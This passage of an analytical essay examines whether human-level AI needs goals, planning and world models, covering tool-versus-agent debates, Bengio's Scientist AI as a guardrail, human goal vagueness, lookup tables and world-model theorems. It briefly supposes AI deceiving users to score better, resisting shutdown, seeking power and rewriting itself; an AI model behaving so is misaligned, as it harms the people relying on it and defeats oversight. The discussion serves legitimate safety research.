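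Shah says he doesn't know how to build such systems, and claims only that nobody knows enough to rule them out. He also thinks a superintelligent AI would quite likely be goal-directed by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient. Drexler is more hopeful. He thinks competition will push people to hand over fast tactical decisions to AI, but that they have much less reason to hand over strategic ones, where the stakes are higher, speed matters less and there is time to evaluate advice.

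### A scientist that does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to build an AI that understands the world without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research plan for such a system, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to calculate how probable an answer to a question is. Both would account for uncertainty, so that the system doesn't settle on one theory when several fit the data.

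A system described as a scientist could still acquire goals, so the plan includes measures to prevent this. The training objective would not depend on what happens in the world after the system answers. It would also have a single best solution, the correct probabilities, so more computing power should bring the system closer to them and leave less room for anything else, such as a goal, to influence its answers.

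Another problem is that predictions can affect what they predict. If a trusted AI announces that a candidate has a 90% chance of winning an election, the announcement may change the vote. An AI rewarded for accuracy could then learn to prefer predictions that come true because it announced them. Bengio and colleagues propose asking the system what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. The answer can't affect that imagined world, though people in the real world may still react to it.

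They expect a Scientist AI to help researchers by proposing hypotheses and designing experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for AI agents. When an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and the action would go ahead only if the risk was low enough.

The Scientist AI plan is a poor example of an AI that matches people at everything, and its authors don't offer it as one. They write that agency "would be required to perform many of the tasks that humans execute". They claim that understanding can be separated from action and would bring many of the benefits on its own. If carrying out a long project counts as a cognitive task, a Scientist AI would need a person or another system to do part of it.

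### Purposes from outside

The philosopher Nicholas Shea, by contrast, starts with systems that clearly do act. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026), he accepts that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but he thinks people impose those purposes from outside, while living things have purposes of their own. He says this remains true even when an AI starts pursuing something its makers didn't intend. He doesn't think an agent has to be made of flesh to have its own purposes. AI systems could develop in that direction, and he sees tiny hints that they are doing so, but people could also choose to keep building them as tools.

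In *What Does AI Want?*, Maarten Boudry draws on Drexler to make a similar distinction. He complains that we use "goal" both for the drives of evolved creatures, which are tied to a sense of self and an urge to survive, and for the narrow targets of digital systems. He says today's systems will sit idle until the end of time if nobody asks them anything. This is true of a model that nobody is running, but a user can start one and tell it to keep working without further prompts.

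Shea holds that whether a purpose is an agent's own depends on how it arises. The debate about AI risk is more often about whether the agent will keep pursuing the purpose and whether anyone can change it. A heat-seeking missile gets its purpose entirely from the people who built it, but it is still dangerous to the pilot of the target aircraft. So Shea's distinction could matter a great deal for whether AI systems deserve moral consideration and still be of little help in predicting how they will respond to someone who tries to switch them off.

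Shea (2026) argues in *Representation and Agency* that a system becomes more of an agent as it gets better at keeping its representations consistent and its behaviour directed to a common purpose. Engineers who want this will have to design or train the system for it. If Shea is right, a system could be very good at many separate tasks without its goals serving a common purpose.

### Tools that search for plans

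The main reply to all these proposals is that a system asked for a plan still has to search for one. That reply goes back to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Karnofsky complained that the institute, now called MIRI, assumed any advanced AI would be an agent and ignored the possibility of a tool.

Karnofsky's model of a tool was Google Maps. It scores several possible routes and displays the best one, and a user who doesn't like that route can ask for another. In his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating, from the data they have, which action would maximize some chosen quantity. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains it to the user. If programmers can separate the calculating from the acting, they can leave out the acting. Karnofsky thought it was a mistake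 to describe such a program as wanting anything, and he saw no reason to expect it to deceive its user.

Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that a tool and an agent would differ much less in how they work inside than in how they behave. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and a system that could plan for anything would have far too many options to check. He gave the example of Rubik's Cube. It is easy to calculate what any sequence of turns does to the cube, but researchers took about thirty years to produce a program that could solve every position in at most 20 moves. They had to study the puzzle's structure and invent new methods. An AI that produced better plans than people can would have to do similar original research. It would also need to model the world, understand what the user wanted and explain its answer, and it could go wrong at any of these tasks.

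Karnofsky's tool clearly plans before it reports to the user, and neither man disputed that. They disagreed about how much difference it makes that the tool only reports its plan and doesn't carry it out.

The answer depends partly on how the system scores its advice. Suppose a medical AI is choosing between two treatments. Treatment A cures 80% of the patients who take it, and treatment B cures 60%. But A sounds frightening, so only 30% of patients accept it after an accurate description, compared with 90% for B. If the AI scores each treatment by what happens to the patients who take it, A scores higher, and describing A misleadingly would not improve its score. If the AI scores its advice by the share of all its patients who are cured, describing A accurately scores 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% and B scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. Misleading patients so that 95% of them accept A scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%, so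 the AI has a reason to mislead.

Drexler had the first kind of scoring in mind when he argued that an AI can optimise its advice without optimising people's willingness to take it. He admits that competition may favour appealing advice anyway. A commenter on Shah's post goes further, proposing an AI that searches its world model for a fixed number of steps and prints its best answer without modelling the effects of printing it. The AI could still be wrong, but it could not set out to deceive people, because that requires predicting how they will react. The commenter considered how to build such an AI an open question. These ideas partly answer Yudkowsky, who described a tool as choosing explanations by their effect on what the user believes.

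An AI that only gives answers doesn't protect a user who carries out a bad plan. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the critique, imagined a tool that receives the request "peace on earth" and invites the user to press Enter. She does, and two years later nothing is left but sunshine and crickets. The tool and the user had together acted as an agent. She would presumably have refused if she had understood the plan, so leaving the last step to a person helps only if the person can follow the reasoning. Yudkowsky's example was a DNA sequence that is supposed to produce a protein that cures cancer. If nobody can check how the protein will fold, the user has to take the answer on faith. A short program could also replace the user by sending each answer straight to machines that carry it out.

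This is a serious objection to relying on tools for safety, but a weaker one to the claim that ability and goals can be separated. In one way it supports that claim. If a short program can turn an answering system into an agent, and whoever writes it can choose the agent's goal, then the answering system already had the ability without having that goal.

That may still leave open whether someone can think up plans without wanting anything at all. In the discussion under Soares's essay on long tasks, one commenter objected that they could think up plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. A defender of the essay replied that this changed the topic, because the original question was whether they could do so without any wants. Like the barrister with her cases, somebody who thinks up such a plan probably wants something, such as to win an argument.

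An AI might need only very modest goals. Karnofsky quoted an earlier remark by Yudkowsky that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Like the later argument that a predictor must steer its own attention, this gives the system goals only about its own thinking. Such a goal can end when the system finds an answer, and it gives the system no reason to care whether another question comes. Training might also produce goals that reach beyond the question, as Soares expects, but searching for a plan doesn't by itself guarantee this.

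### Planning without lasting goals

Karnofsky, Drexler, and Chen and colleagues deny that a capable AI must have lasting goals of its own. Shea says only that present systems lack such goals, in his particular sense of "own". Most of these writers would also deny that a human-level system must act as if it were maximising one utility function. Karnofsky accepts that one could fit such a function to the behaviour of Google Maps, but says that no such function drives it. Drexler says the same of a collection of services, even if each service is a perfectly rational agent within its own task.

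People who make this case object much less to goal-directed behaviour as long as it serves a task that somebody has set, because a service that gave up at the first obstacle would not be very useful.

People who make this case generally don't deny that such an AI would plan. Drexler describes planning as a service that AI could provide, and Karnofsky's tool plans for every query. Even a Scientist AI would have to plan in order to design experiments, because choosing the most informative one means predicting what several might reveal and comparing them. This is planning toward a goal set by the question, though Bengio and colleagues would not call it agency.

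Shah comes closest to denying that human-level intelligence requires planning toward goals. He points out that people can write programs that choose actions without searching through options and rating their consequences, and he thinks this remains possible however intelligent the program is. A reader gave the example of a logic program that only proves or disproves statements. Shah agreed, but added that if somebody uses it to find the action that maximises some quantity, the resulting behaviour is goal-directed. His argument shows that such programs can exist, but not that one could do everything people do.

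One can therefore accept all four premises of the argument for planning and still think that an AI could match people without goals of its own. Anyone who also wants to deny that planning is necessary needs to show that something else could replace it, such as a vast set of learned habits or the enormous lookup table that philosopher Tim Maudlin mentions in his reply to Chen and colleagues.

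## The objection that human goals are vague, changeable and sometimes absent

Both cases so far assume that people have goals and plan toward them. A third position starts from doubts about this. Human goals are often vague, they change, and for much of the day people seem to act without any. People have human-level intelligence by definition, so if they manage without clear and lasting goals, such goals aren't necessary for it, and a machine could do without them too.

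This reasoning is valid, but it matters which people lack goals, and during which tasks. Only humanity as a whole can do nearly every cognitive task that people can do. No single person can. A heart surgeon, for example, usually can't design a bridge. So the fact that some people go through life without plans isn't enough to support the objection if the people who design bridges plan while designing them.

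### Vague goals

A chess program has a test for checkmate before it starts searching, but a student finishing school who wants a good career has no such test for one. The philosopher David Wiggins (1975), drawing on Aristotle, thought that deliberation often has to supply the test. People begin with a vague idea of what they want, and working out what would satisfy it is an intellectual problem in its own right. Seidman (2008), in *Caring and the Boundary-Driven Structure of Practical Deliberation*, similarly distinguishes finding the best means to a well-defined end from working out what a vague end requires, as when someone asks what the decent thing to do would be.

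Reflection can also reveal an underlying goal. *Deliberation, rationality, and reasoning* (2016) takes from Aristotle the idea that the things people pursue often derive from something more fundamental. The student may find that she wanted to be a doctor mainly to be useful, which she could also be as a nurse or plumber.

Suppose she has three jobs in mind and marks each out of ten for pay and for free time. Law gets 9 for pay and 3 for free time, library work gets 5 and 8, and a job in her uncle's shop gets 4 and 2. If pay counts for a share *w* of the decision and free time for the rest, law scores 9*w* + 3(1 − *w*) and library work scores 5*w* + 8(1 − *w*). Law scores higher if *w* is more than 5/9, and library work scores higher if it is less. Her goal of "a good career" doesn't give her a value for *w*, so she will spend much of her deliberation finding out what she thinks about money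 and free evenings, perhaps by imagining herself as a forty-year-old lawyer.

Even so, her vague aim can guide a search. The shop is worse than the library in both pay and free time, so she can reject it without knowing *w*. She can also plan the steps that law and library work both require, such as passing her exams. She doesn't need an exact value of *w* to choose between those two either. If she decides that pay matters no more than free time, *w* is at most a half and library work is the better option.

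Real careers are harder to compare than this, because the student's other aims affect what she should count as a good career. The philosopher Henry Richardson discusses this difficulty in *Rational Deliberation of Ends*. He notes that it often helps to make an end more concrete before acting on it, but that other ends affect how a person should do this, and they may conflict. He still defends the process as rational, and tries to explain how people can avoid choosing arbitrarily.

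Vagueness is therefore a poor reason to think that people don't plan. It is a stronger objection to the idea that people could supply all of an AI's goals. If a minister asks an AI to design a fair exam system, she leaves most of the goal unspecified. "Fair" might mean that the same answers always get the same mark, or that pupils from poor schools have the same chance of a top grade, and a design that does well on one may do badly on the other. The AI can ask her which she meant, but it can't ask about everything, so a human-level system will sometimes have to decide part of the goal itself.

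### Changeable goals

James March, who studied how organisations make decisions, told Dong and Workiewicz (2017) that he and his colleagues had found preferences "somewhat unstable, generally inconsistent, and generally not very precise". In *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, March (1978) points out that a rational choice involves guessing both what an action will lead to and what the person will want by then. An eighteen-year-old who starts training as a vet has to guess whether she will qualify and whether she will still want to treat animals if she does.

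March also thought it was often wrong to assume that goals come before actions. For example, a man who joins a choir because his friend doesn't want to go alone may develop a goal of his own by singing in it, and three years later arrange his working week around rehearsals.

People can even take up a goal for an evening. Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, describes friends opening a new board game. They don't care about the green tokens until they read in the rules that whoever collects the most will win. They then try hard to collect them until the game ends, when they stop caring about the tokens and put them all in a bag.

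For some players this is easy to explain. They want to win whatever they play, and tonight they need green tokens to win. Nguyen is more interested in players who adopt even the wish to win for the sake of the struggle. He once took up racquetball with his wife for health and enjoyment, and he tried hard to beat her during a match. If a professional had offered free lessons to him alone, he could sensibly have refused because they would have made the matches lopsided, whereas someone who simply wanted to win would have accepted.

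Nguyen adds that players have to put the larger purpose out of mind while they play. A friend's ten-year-old son so enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly that whenever his father was about to lose, the boy offered him free cash in order to bankrupt him again. This makes sense as a way to prolong the fun, but it spoils the game.

People can plan hard toward a goal and then drop it without regret. The blogger nostalgebraist asks why an AI could not, like a person, plan in many areas without a fixed overall goal.

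Racquetball is not the best evidence for this, because Nguyen decides when to play and whether to take lessons based on a lasting concern for health and enjoyment. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp makes a related criticism in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*. She agrees with Nguyen that human agency is "fluid and fleeting", but argues that his account still relies on the traditional picture it was meant to question, that of an enduring self with goals. The man in the choir is a better example because his devotion to it did not come from an earlier plan, though someone could always say that he had wanted company all along.

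A changing goal is still a goal while somebody holds it, and a person can briefly hold a goal that reaches far into the future. A woman who joins a religious movement in a week of enthusiasm may sign over her house to it so that its work will continue after her death. If she loses interest a month later, the movement still owns the house. An AI whose goals changed every week could likewise do something permanent before its goal changed, and it would have a reason to avoid being switched off if this would stop it from finishing.

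### Goals that stay small

Human goals also tend to stay within ordinary limits. Suppose someone wants a library book by Friday, and a reservation at her local branch has a 97% chance of getting it to her. Reserving it at three branches, each with the same independent chance, would take a few clicks and raise her chance to 99.997%, but hardly anyone does this.

Perhaps the clicks aren't worth it to her. But the idea may not even occur to her, because her goal is to get the book in the usual way, not to make it as likely as possible that she has it. If she could get the book only by overthrowing the mayor, she would read something else, without needing to weigh whether the book was worth it.

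This matters to the argument that a capable planner will seek power, because that argument depends on the planner pursuing its goal by whatever means work. Suppose developers train an AI to make trains run on time, and the only thing it can do in training is rearrange the timetable. It might learn the goal of making trains punctual by any means, or only by rearranging the timetable. Both goals would earn the same reward, so the developers can't tell from its training results which it has learned. An AI with the narrower goal would still plan, perhaps very well, but it would have no reason to take over the transport ministry.

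Human goals are a poor guide to which goal the AI would have. Most people keep most of their goals small, but a few spend decades trying to abolish slavery or build an industry, and people pursue goals, such as launching rockets, that played no part in their ancestors' survival. The AI might also be trained on tasks less confined than making a timetable. If developers reward it for finishing large, open-ended projects, it will practice finding unusual means, and "the usual way" may no longer limit it much.

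### Acting from habit, role and custom

The driver who ends up at work when she meant to go to the doctor has a goal but fails to act on it. March thought that much deliberate conduct doesn't start from goals either. People plan when they follow what he called the logic of consequences, but when they follow the logic of appropriateness, they ask what kind of person they are, what kind of situation they are in, and what such a person is supposed to do in it.

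Olsen and March, in *The logic of appropriateness*, describe people as following rules because they see them as natural, rightful, expected and legitimate. A juror can listen carefully through a dull trial because that is what jurors do, without thinking that her attention will change the verdict. March's example was the commandment against murder, which has no exception for murders that would have good consequences.

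Either logic can be reduced to the other, by treating rules as summaries of what has worked in the past or by treating working out consequences as something certain people learn they are supposed to do. March found neither reduction productive. He thought most people use both logics, at different times and with some tension between them.

People can also follow a role and plan at the same time. A nurse may never ask herself whether to look after her patients, because that is part of her role, but she still has to plan how to get six of them washed before the doctor arrives. An AI that people had trained to play a role could likewise take its goals from that role and plan how to achieve them.

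A more radical view is that human long-term planning is a set of customs that people pick up from one another. The case for it begins with the difficulty of learning such planning by trial and error. A child who drops a cup can learn from the result because she sees it break at once, but a worker who starts paying into a pension at 25 gets the result forty years later, and only once. She can't have learned to save that way. She probably saves because her employer gave her a form, her parents thought it was sensible, and people like her have pensions, rather than because she imagined several possible old ages and compared them.

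On this view, customs look planned because people copy others who have done well. Useful customs spread over many generations, much as natural selection favored spiders whose webs caught prey. Even an ambitious company founder is playing a role that other people admire, and the role includes talking about her goals.

This is plausible for pensions but much less so for new tasks, because custom can only preserve what somebody has already tried. In 1962 NASA had to decide how to land people on the Moon, a task for which no society had a custom. Its engineers compared sending one huge rocket all the way, assembling a ship in Earth orbit, and leaving the main ship in lunar orbit while a small craft went down. They chose the last option after estimating the weight, cost and risk of each.

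A defender of the radical view could answer that engineers learn to compare options from other engineers. They do, but they are still planning, just as a child who learns long division from a teacher is still dividing. The source of the skill matters more to the worry, raised on Arbital, that planning might appear by itself in an AI trained hard on difficult problems. If people learn to plan as a collection of separate social practices, human history gives less reason to expect one general ability to plan to emerge that way. Examples such as pensions and Moon landings can't settle how much of human planning is custom, but experiments on how far ahead people plan may help.

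Even people with clear goals often do little planning toward them. *Humans are not automatically strategic* argues that most people usually pursue their goals in far less effective ways than they could find if they tried. According to the essay, this is because most ways of doing anything fail, just as most possible answers to a calculus question are wrong, and neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard enough toward the few that work.

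Yudkowsky and Soares can grant this and still hold that humanity's great achievements took tenacity. But in *If Anyone Builds It* they credit those achievements to tenacious institutions as well as individuals, and an institution can persist when none of its members would. If a cathedral took 150 years to build, most of the masons worked on it for wages, because masonry was their trade. The finished cathedral shows that something in the arrangement was tenacious, but it doesn't show that every skilled person involved was.

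Their point is stronger for thinking that one person has to do alone. A mathematician who spends seven years on a proof may be the only person who understands it well enough to continue. After her fourth approach fails, she can't work out what to try next from her habits or her job title.

### Plans as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman describes a way of planning that fits people with vague, changeable goals better than constant calculation does. He treats an intention as part of an incomplete plan. Suppose a couple decide in March to move to Leeds in September. They don't yet have a flat, a van or a school for their daughter, but the plan already serves three functions that Bratman lists in the summary of his 2016 lectures. It settles a question about the future, so they can stop comparing Leeds with Bristol. It poses problems of means, since they now need somewhere to live. It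 also filters the possible solutions, so they can quickly reject their present landlord's offer of a cheap two-year lease.

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) uses the same idea in a design for artificial agents. An agent with limited time and computing power can't keep weighing everything against everything else, so a major role of plans in this design is to limit further reasoning.

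If the move involves five decisions with four options each, a couple who settle them one at a time consider at most 5 × 4 = 20 options, instead of comparing 4⁵ = 1,024 complete plans. They may miss the best combination, for example by choosing Leeds before they discover that the ideal school is in York. They may also take the first flat that is good enough without viewing the rest. If something important changes, such as the job in Leeds falling through, they can reconsider.

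An agent with unlimited time to think would need such commitments less, since it could work out the best thing to do again every morning. The couple would find that exhausting, and so would the people who depend on their plans, such as the removal firm and the new school. Bratman thinks plans help people coordinate with one another as well as organise their own lives over time.

The couple are planning. They choose between flats by predicting what it would be like to live in each, and if the van breaks down they will hire another. But they don't need to assign a number to every possible outcome, or have a single aim that governs the move, their marriage and their choice of holidays. A maximiser might also stick to its plans if thinking took time and effort, but "maximising" would then be a standard for judging the couple's way of choosing rather than a description of it.

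### How much of each claim survives

This objection hardly affects the claim that a human-level system behaves in a goal-directed way. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* uses a behavioural test of wanting. By that test, a father who gets his children to school despite snow, a flat tyre and a lost shoe wants them to be there, even if he can't define a good education or may care less about punctuality next year. People are less goal-directed when they follow custom or give up on a library book at the first odd obstacle, but a human-level system must also match them when they persist.

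The claim that such a system plans internally also withstands this objection, although people probably plan less than they suppose, and a machine might replace some of that planning with customs learned from them. To show that custom could replace all of it, someone would have to explain how people could have reached the Moon without planning.

Human-level intelligence can't require a single fixed overall goal, since most people plainly don't have one, but it may still require lasting goals of some kind. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people have no single goal. They point out in If Anyone Builds It that evolution could have given people only a drive to have descendants, and left them to pursue hot meals and sharper axes as means to it. Instead it gave them a separate desire for hot meals. That desire still lasts a lifetime. The man in the choir and the players with their green tokens have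 lasting goals too, and it is hard to think of a capable adult who has none. Any evidence that human abilities can exist without lasting goals will therefore have to come from machines.

The objection is strongest against the claim that a human-level system must act as if it were maximising one utility function. *Goals and plans in decision making* describes how economists have usually treated particular goals as ways of increasing utility, which puts them all on one scale. People don't seem to value everything on one scale, and Richardson asks whether a single measure could cover all values even in principle. Organisations don't seem to use one scale either. March observed that they often attend to conflicting goals one after another. For example, a factory's sales staff may want many varieties while its production staff want long runs of one, and the managers may satisfy sales this month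 and production the next without ever working out a trade-off. People and their organisations already have human-level ability, so that ability can't require more consistency than they have.

Some who accept this still expect an AI to turn itself into a maximiser, because doing so would help it make more progress toward its goals. The same reasoning should apply to people and factories, but they mostly haven't become maximisers. One explanation is that people can't rewrite their own brains, whereas an AI might be able to edit its own program. Theorems about utility and experiments on inconsistent choices bear on how strong the pressure toward consistency would be. But if an agent's goals conflict, aiming for more progress toward them doesn't determine which should give way. The factory could become perfectly consistent by always siding with sales, but the production staff wouldn't consider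 that progress toward their goals.

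## Whether success at many tasks proves that an agent plans

A noughts-and-crosses program that looks up its moves in a table can play exactly as well as one that searches ahead. If someone could write a similar table for everything people do, a system using it could match human ability without planning. No amount of success would then prove that a system plans.

The philosopher Ned Block made the best-known argument of this kind in 1981. Tim Maudlin revived it in 2026 on Daily Nous, in reply to Chen and colleagues, who define general intelligence by the tasks a system can do. Maudlin wrote that a large enough lookup table could handle any task with typed inputs and outputs, but that the only intelligence involved would belong to the people who programmed it.

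### How large the table would be

A table for conversation has to list every way the conversation could have gone so far, with a reply to each, because a good reply depends on what came before. Suppose a conversation has 20 turns and the person can type any of 1,000 messages at each turn. The last turn alone needs 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ entries. The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so at one atom per entry the table would take ten billion Earths. With 27 turns, it would have more entries than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe. Noughts and crosses, by comparison, has at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements of the board.

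Maudlin knew this reply and called it true but "beside the point". If an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour at all, the behaviour alone doesn't establish intelligence. He thinks we rightly use other evidence too, such as knowing that another person has a brain like ours. A quick look is enough to recognise fruit in a grocery store, unless you know that somebody has been making convincing fakes.

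He is right that behaviour doesn't logically imply intelligence, and it doesn't logically imply planning either. The table shows that "it can do everything people do, so it plans" is not a valid inference by itself. But the question about AI concerns machines that somebody could build, and the table is too large for anyone to build. It therefore gives us no reason to expect that a real human-level system would get by without planning. For that we would need an example that fits inside a computer.

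Compressing the table doesn't help much. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a 2025 post, points out that even under the most efficient code, a table keeps growing with the number of entries, while a program that calculates the answers does not. A table of sums for every pair of numbers up to a million has 10¹² rows. The addition method children learn at school takes a few lines and also works for larger numbers. In the comments, a reader asked about mixtures, such as a program that simplifies the input by a rule and then looks up the result. The reply was that programs range from short to long, but a table still differs in kind because one can point to the row for any particular input.

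So a human-level system must calculate many of its answers. It doesn't follow that it calculates them by planning.

### What control requires

Some theorists have asked what any successful agent must contain, whatever its internal design. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's "good regulator" theorem of 1970 shows that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps a system as predictable as possible always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby count this rule of response as a model, even if it prescribes the same action in every state. The result is therefore much weaker than the theorem's famous slogan, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

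The Touchette–Lloyd theorem, which *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* explains, is more informative. Suppose a dial is equally likely to point to any of eight positions, which is three bits of uncertainty, and an agent can turn it by any number of clicks. An agent that can't see the dial achieves nothing, since all eight positions remain equally likely whatever it does. To bring the dial to zero every time, it needs three bits of information about where the dial started. In general,

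ΔH ≤ ΔH(blind) + I(*X*;*A*)

where ΔH is the uncertainty the agent removes, ΔH(blind) is the most that any agent could remove without looking, and I(*X*;*A*) is the information that its action carries about the starting state. If the dial had a reset button, a blind agent could remove all three bits.

This is a real requirement, but a thermostat can meet it by sensing the temperature. The required information is about the present, but a planner also needs to know what its actions would lead to.

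### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about that second kind of knowledge. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could arise without any internal representation of it. Richens and colleagues wanted to know whether this approach offered a shortcut to human-level AI.

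The environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent can choose from at least two actions, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always knows which state it is in, and it can reach any state from any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of those probabilities.

The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action, either now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals combine these in sequence, and the number of parts is the goal's depth. If a goal offers alternatives, its depth is that of the longest one. For example, if a maintenance robot must either repair a machine in 12 steps, each with the right outcome, or find an engineer and report the fault, the goal's depth is 12.

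Even a perfect robot may fail through bad luck, so Richens and colleagues compare the agent with the best possible agent. If the agent's failure rate is δ, its chance of achieving each goal up to depth *n* is at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible chance for that goal. They call this a regret bound. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this robot must succeed at least 72% of the time.

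They proved that anyone who can see what such an agent chooses for different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a probability of 0.3 and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.048 if the agent can handle goals of depth 201, and at most 0.015 at depth 2,001. Even a poor agent can need an accurate model. If it has only a tenth of the best possible chance of success but maintains that level for goals up to depth 20,001, the error is again at most 0.015.

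The bound is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, a δ of 0.1 and a depth of 201, the permitted error is 0.0033, more than three times the probability. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard.

To see how the proof works, imagine a robot and a sticking door that opens on 30% of pushes. We don't know the 30%, and want to find it out from the robot's choices. We give the robot a goal with two alternatives:

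- Press the green button, then push the door 100 times and have it open at most *k* times.
- Press the red button, then push the door 100 times and have it open more than *k* times.

The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so it can only bet on one alternative, and the button it presses shows which one. The goal has a depth of 201, counting the button press, the 100 pushes and their 100 results.

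We now ask again with increasing values of *k*. When *k* is 29, the chance of at most 29 openings is 46%, so a robot that always bets correctly presses red. When *k* is 30, the chance of at most 30 openings is 55%, so it presses green. The algorithm in the paper takes the lowest *k* at which the robot presses green, subtracts a half and divides by the number of pushes, which gives 29.5/100 = 0.295. Such a robot switches to green at 30 only if the true probability is between about 0.296 and 0.306, so the estimate is off by at most about one percentage point.

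An imperfect robot gives a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.2, it may choose the less likely alternative as long as that alternative's chance is at least 80% of the other's. It could then switch at 29, 30 or 31, so the estimate would be between 0.285 and 0.305. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives the whole world model.

Richens and colleagues also considered agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent pushes the door rather than kicking it if pushing works 90% of the time and kicking 60%. It would make the same choice if the figures were 3% and 2%, because it needs to know only which action is best. Richens and colleagues proved that even if all of an agent's choices of this kind are perfect, each probability could still have any value, since every choice is equally good in a world where all actions have the same effects. A system could therefore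 do well at one-step tasks with something like a habit for each. But people do tasks with many steps, so a system that matches them can't rely on this exception.

The environment in their experiment had 20 states and five actions, so there were 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities to recover. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering. With the algorithm's depth setting at 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least-trained agents to 0.034 for the most-trained. This was encouraging because every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover them. But these agents had explicit world models and used them to choose their actions, so the experiment tested whether the algorithm could recover an existing model, not whether an agent built without a model would acquire one.

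### Agents that gamble, forget and sometimes fail

The theorem assumes an agent that never acts at random, sees everything relevant and meets the same standard on every goal. Neither people nor current AI systems satisfy any of these assumptions. Several papers from 2026 relax them.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below a half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin at every red-or-green choice would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet an observer would learn nothing from its choices.

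He also found that much simpler goals are enough. For the sticking door, the agent could choose between the door opening on one push and the door staying shut on several pushes in a row. An agent that prefers three failures in a row (34% likely) to one opening (30%), but one opening to four failures in a row (24%), has revealed that the probability of the door opening on a push is between 0.276 and 0.318. So the theorem doesn't require agents to handle goals with a vast number of alternatives.

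Richens and colleagues require a minimum standard on every goal, but *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only good performance on average. Its proof also treats goals as bets. Suppose one outcome has an 80% chance and the other 20%. An agent that bets on the less likely outcome a tenth of the time succeeds 74% of the time, 7.5% below the best possible rate of 80%. An agent whose average shortfall is small can't often be wrong about bets this lopsided, so its choices must reflect which outcomes are likely.

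Nayebi also considered agents that can't see everything. Such an agent needs memory, because two situations that look the same may have different histories and call for different predictions. If the agent does well on tasks that depend on the difference, its memory must distinguish the two situations. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) goes further and considers agents that aren't told their task. Richens and colleagues recover the model by changing the agent's goal and observing how its choices change. When there is no stated goal to vary, whatever the agent knows about the world must be in its memory of past events.

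Requiring one standard at every depth is also a problem. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that no imperfect agent can meet such a standard, at least if it never acts at random and considers only its goal and the current state. For any δ below 1, the agent will miss the standard on some sufficiently deep goal. Small faults add up, so an agent that is 1% worse than the best agent at a step it must repeat 500 times succeeds less than 1% as often as the best agent. They therefore test single transitions on which a long task may depend, such as logging in to a website. Their test requires the true probability for comparison, so it can only check whether an agent knows what the tester already knows.

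We would expect this of a human-level system. People know a great deal about doors and websites but very little about most of the world's probabilities, so a system can match them without an accurate model of everything. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test.

### Having a world model and planning with it

These results describe the information in an agent's choices but don't show how the agent makes them. Richens and colleagues write that their theorem proves the existence of a world model "encoded in the agent's policy" (its rule for choosing actions), not that the agent uses the model to plan. The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models*, but "contain" describes the result better than "need".

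The theorem applies even to a lookup table that lists the right action for every goal and every history up to some depth. The table's entries meet the regret bound, so the algorithm can recover the probabilities from them, but looking up an action involves no prediction. Similarly, someone could draw a street map from the memory of a driver who knows every route by heart, even if she never consults a map.

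The theorem shows that an outsider with the right algorithm can extract information about the world from an agent's choices. The agent itself may be unable to predict anything with that information, or may not use it to compare options. An agent could also know more than its choices reveal. If it has a good model but plans badly, it may fail too many goals for the algorithm to work.

The goals in the proof don't require much planning either. Cifuentes shows that when the agent can't see which state it is in, it can bet at the first step and then act at random, since it will eventually reach the door and push it often enough. The only reasoning it needs is the arithmetic for the bet. He adds that this works because the agent has unlimited time, and that the theorem might fail if goals rewarded speed. Most human tasks have deadlines, which make acting at random a poor strategy, and the theorem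 doesn't establish what strategy would replace it.

The requirement of many goals also matters, because an agent with only one goal can manage with far less information. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, it needs only one action for each state. There are 5²⁰ possible sets of choices, so knowing the best set gives at most 20 × log₂5 ≈ 46 bits, which is very little information about the environment's 2,000 transition probabilities. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) studies how much the best choices for a single goal reveal about the world, and explicitly makes no claim about the form an internal model must take.

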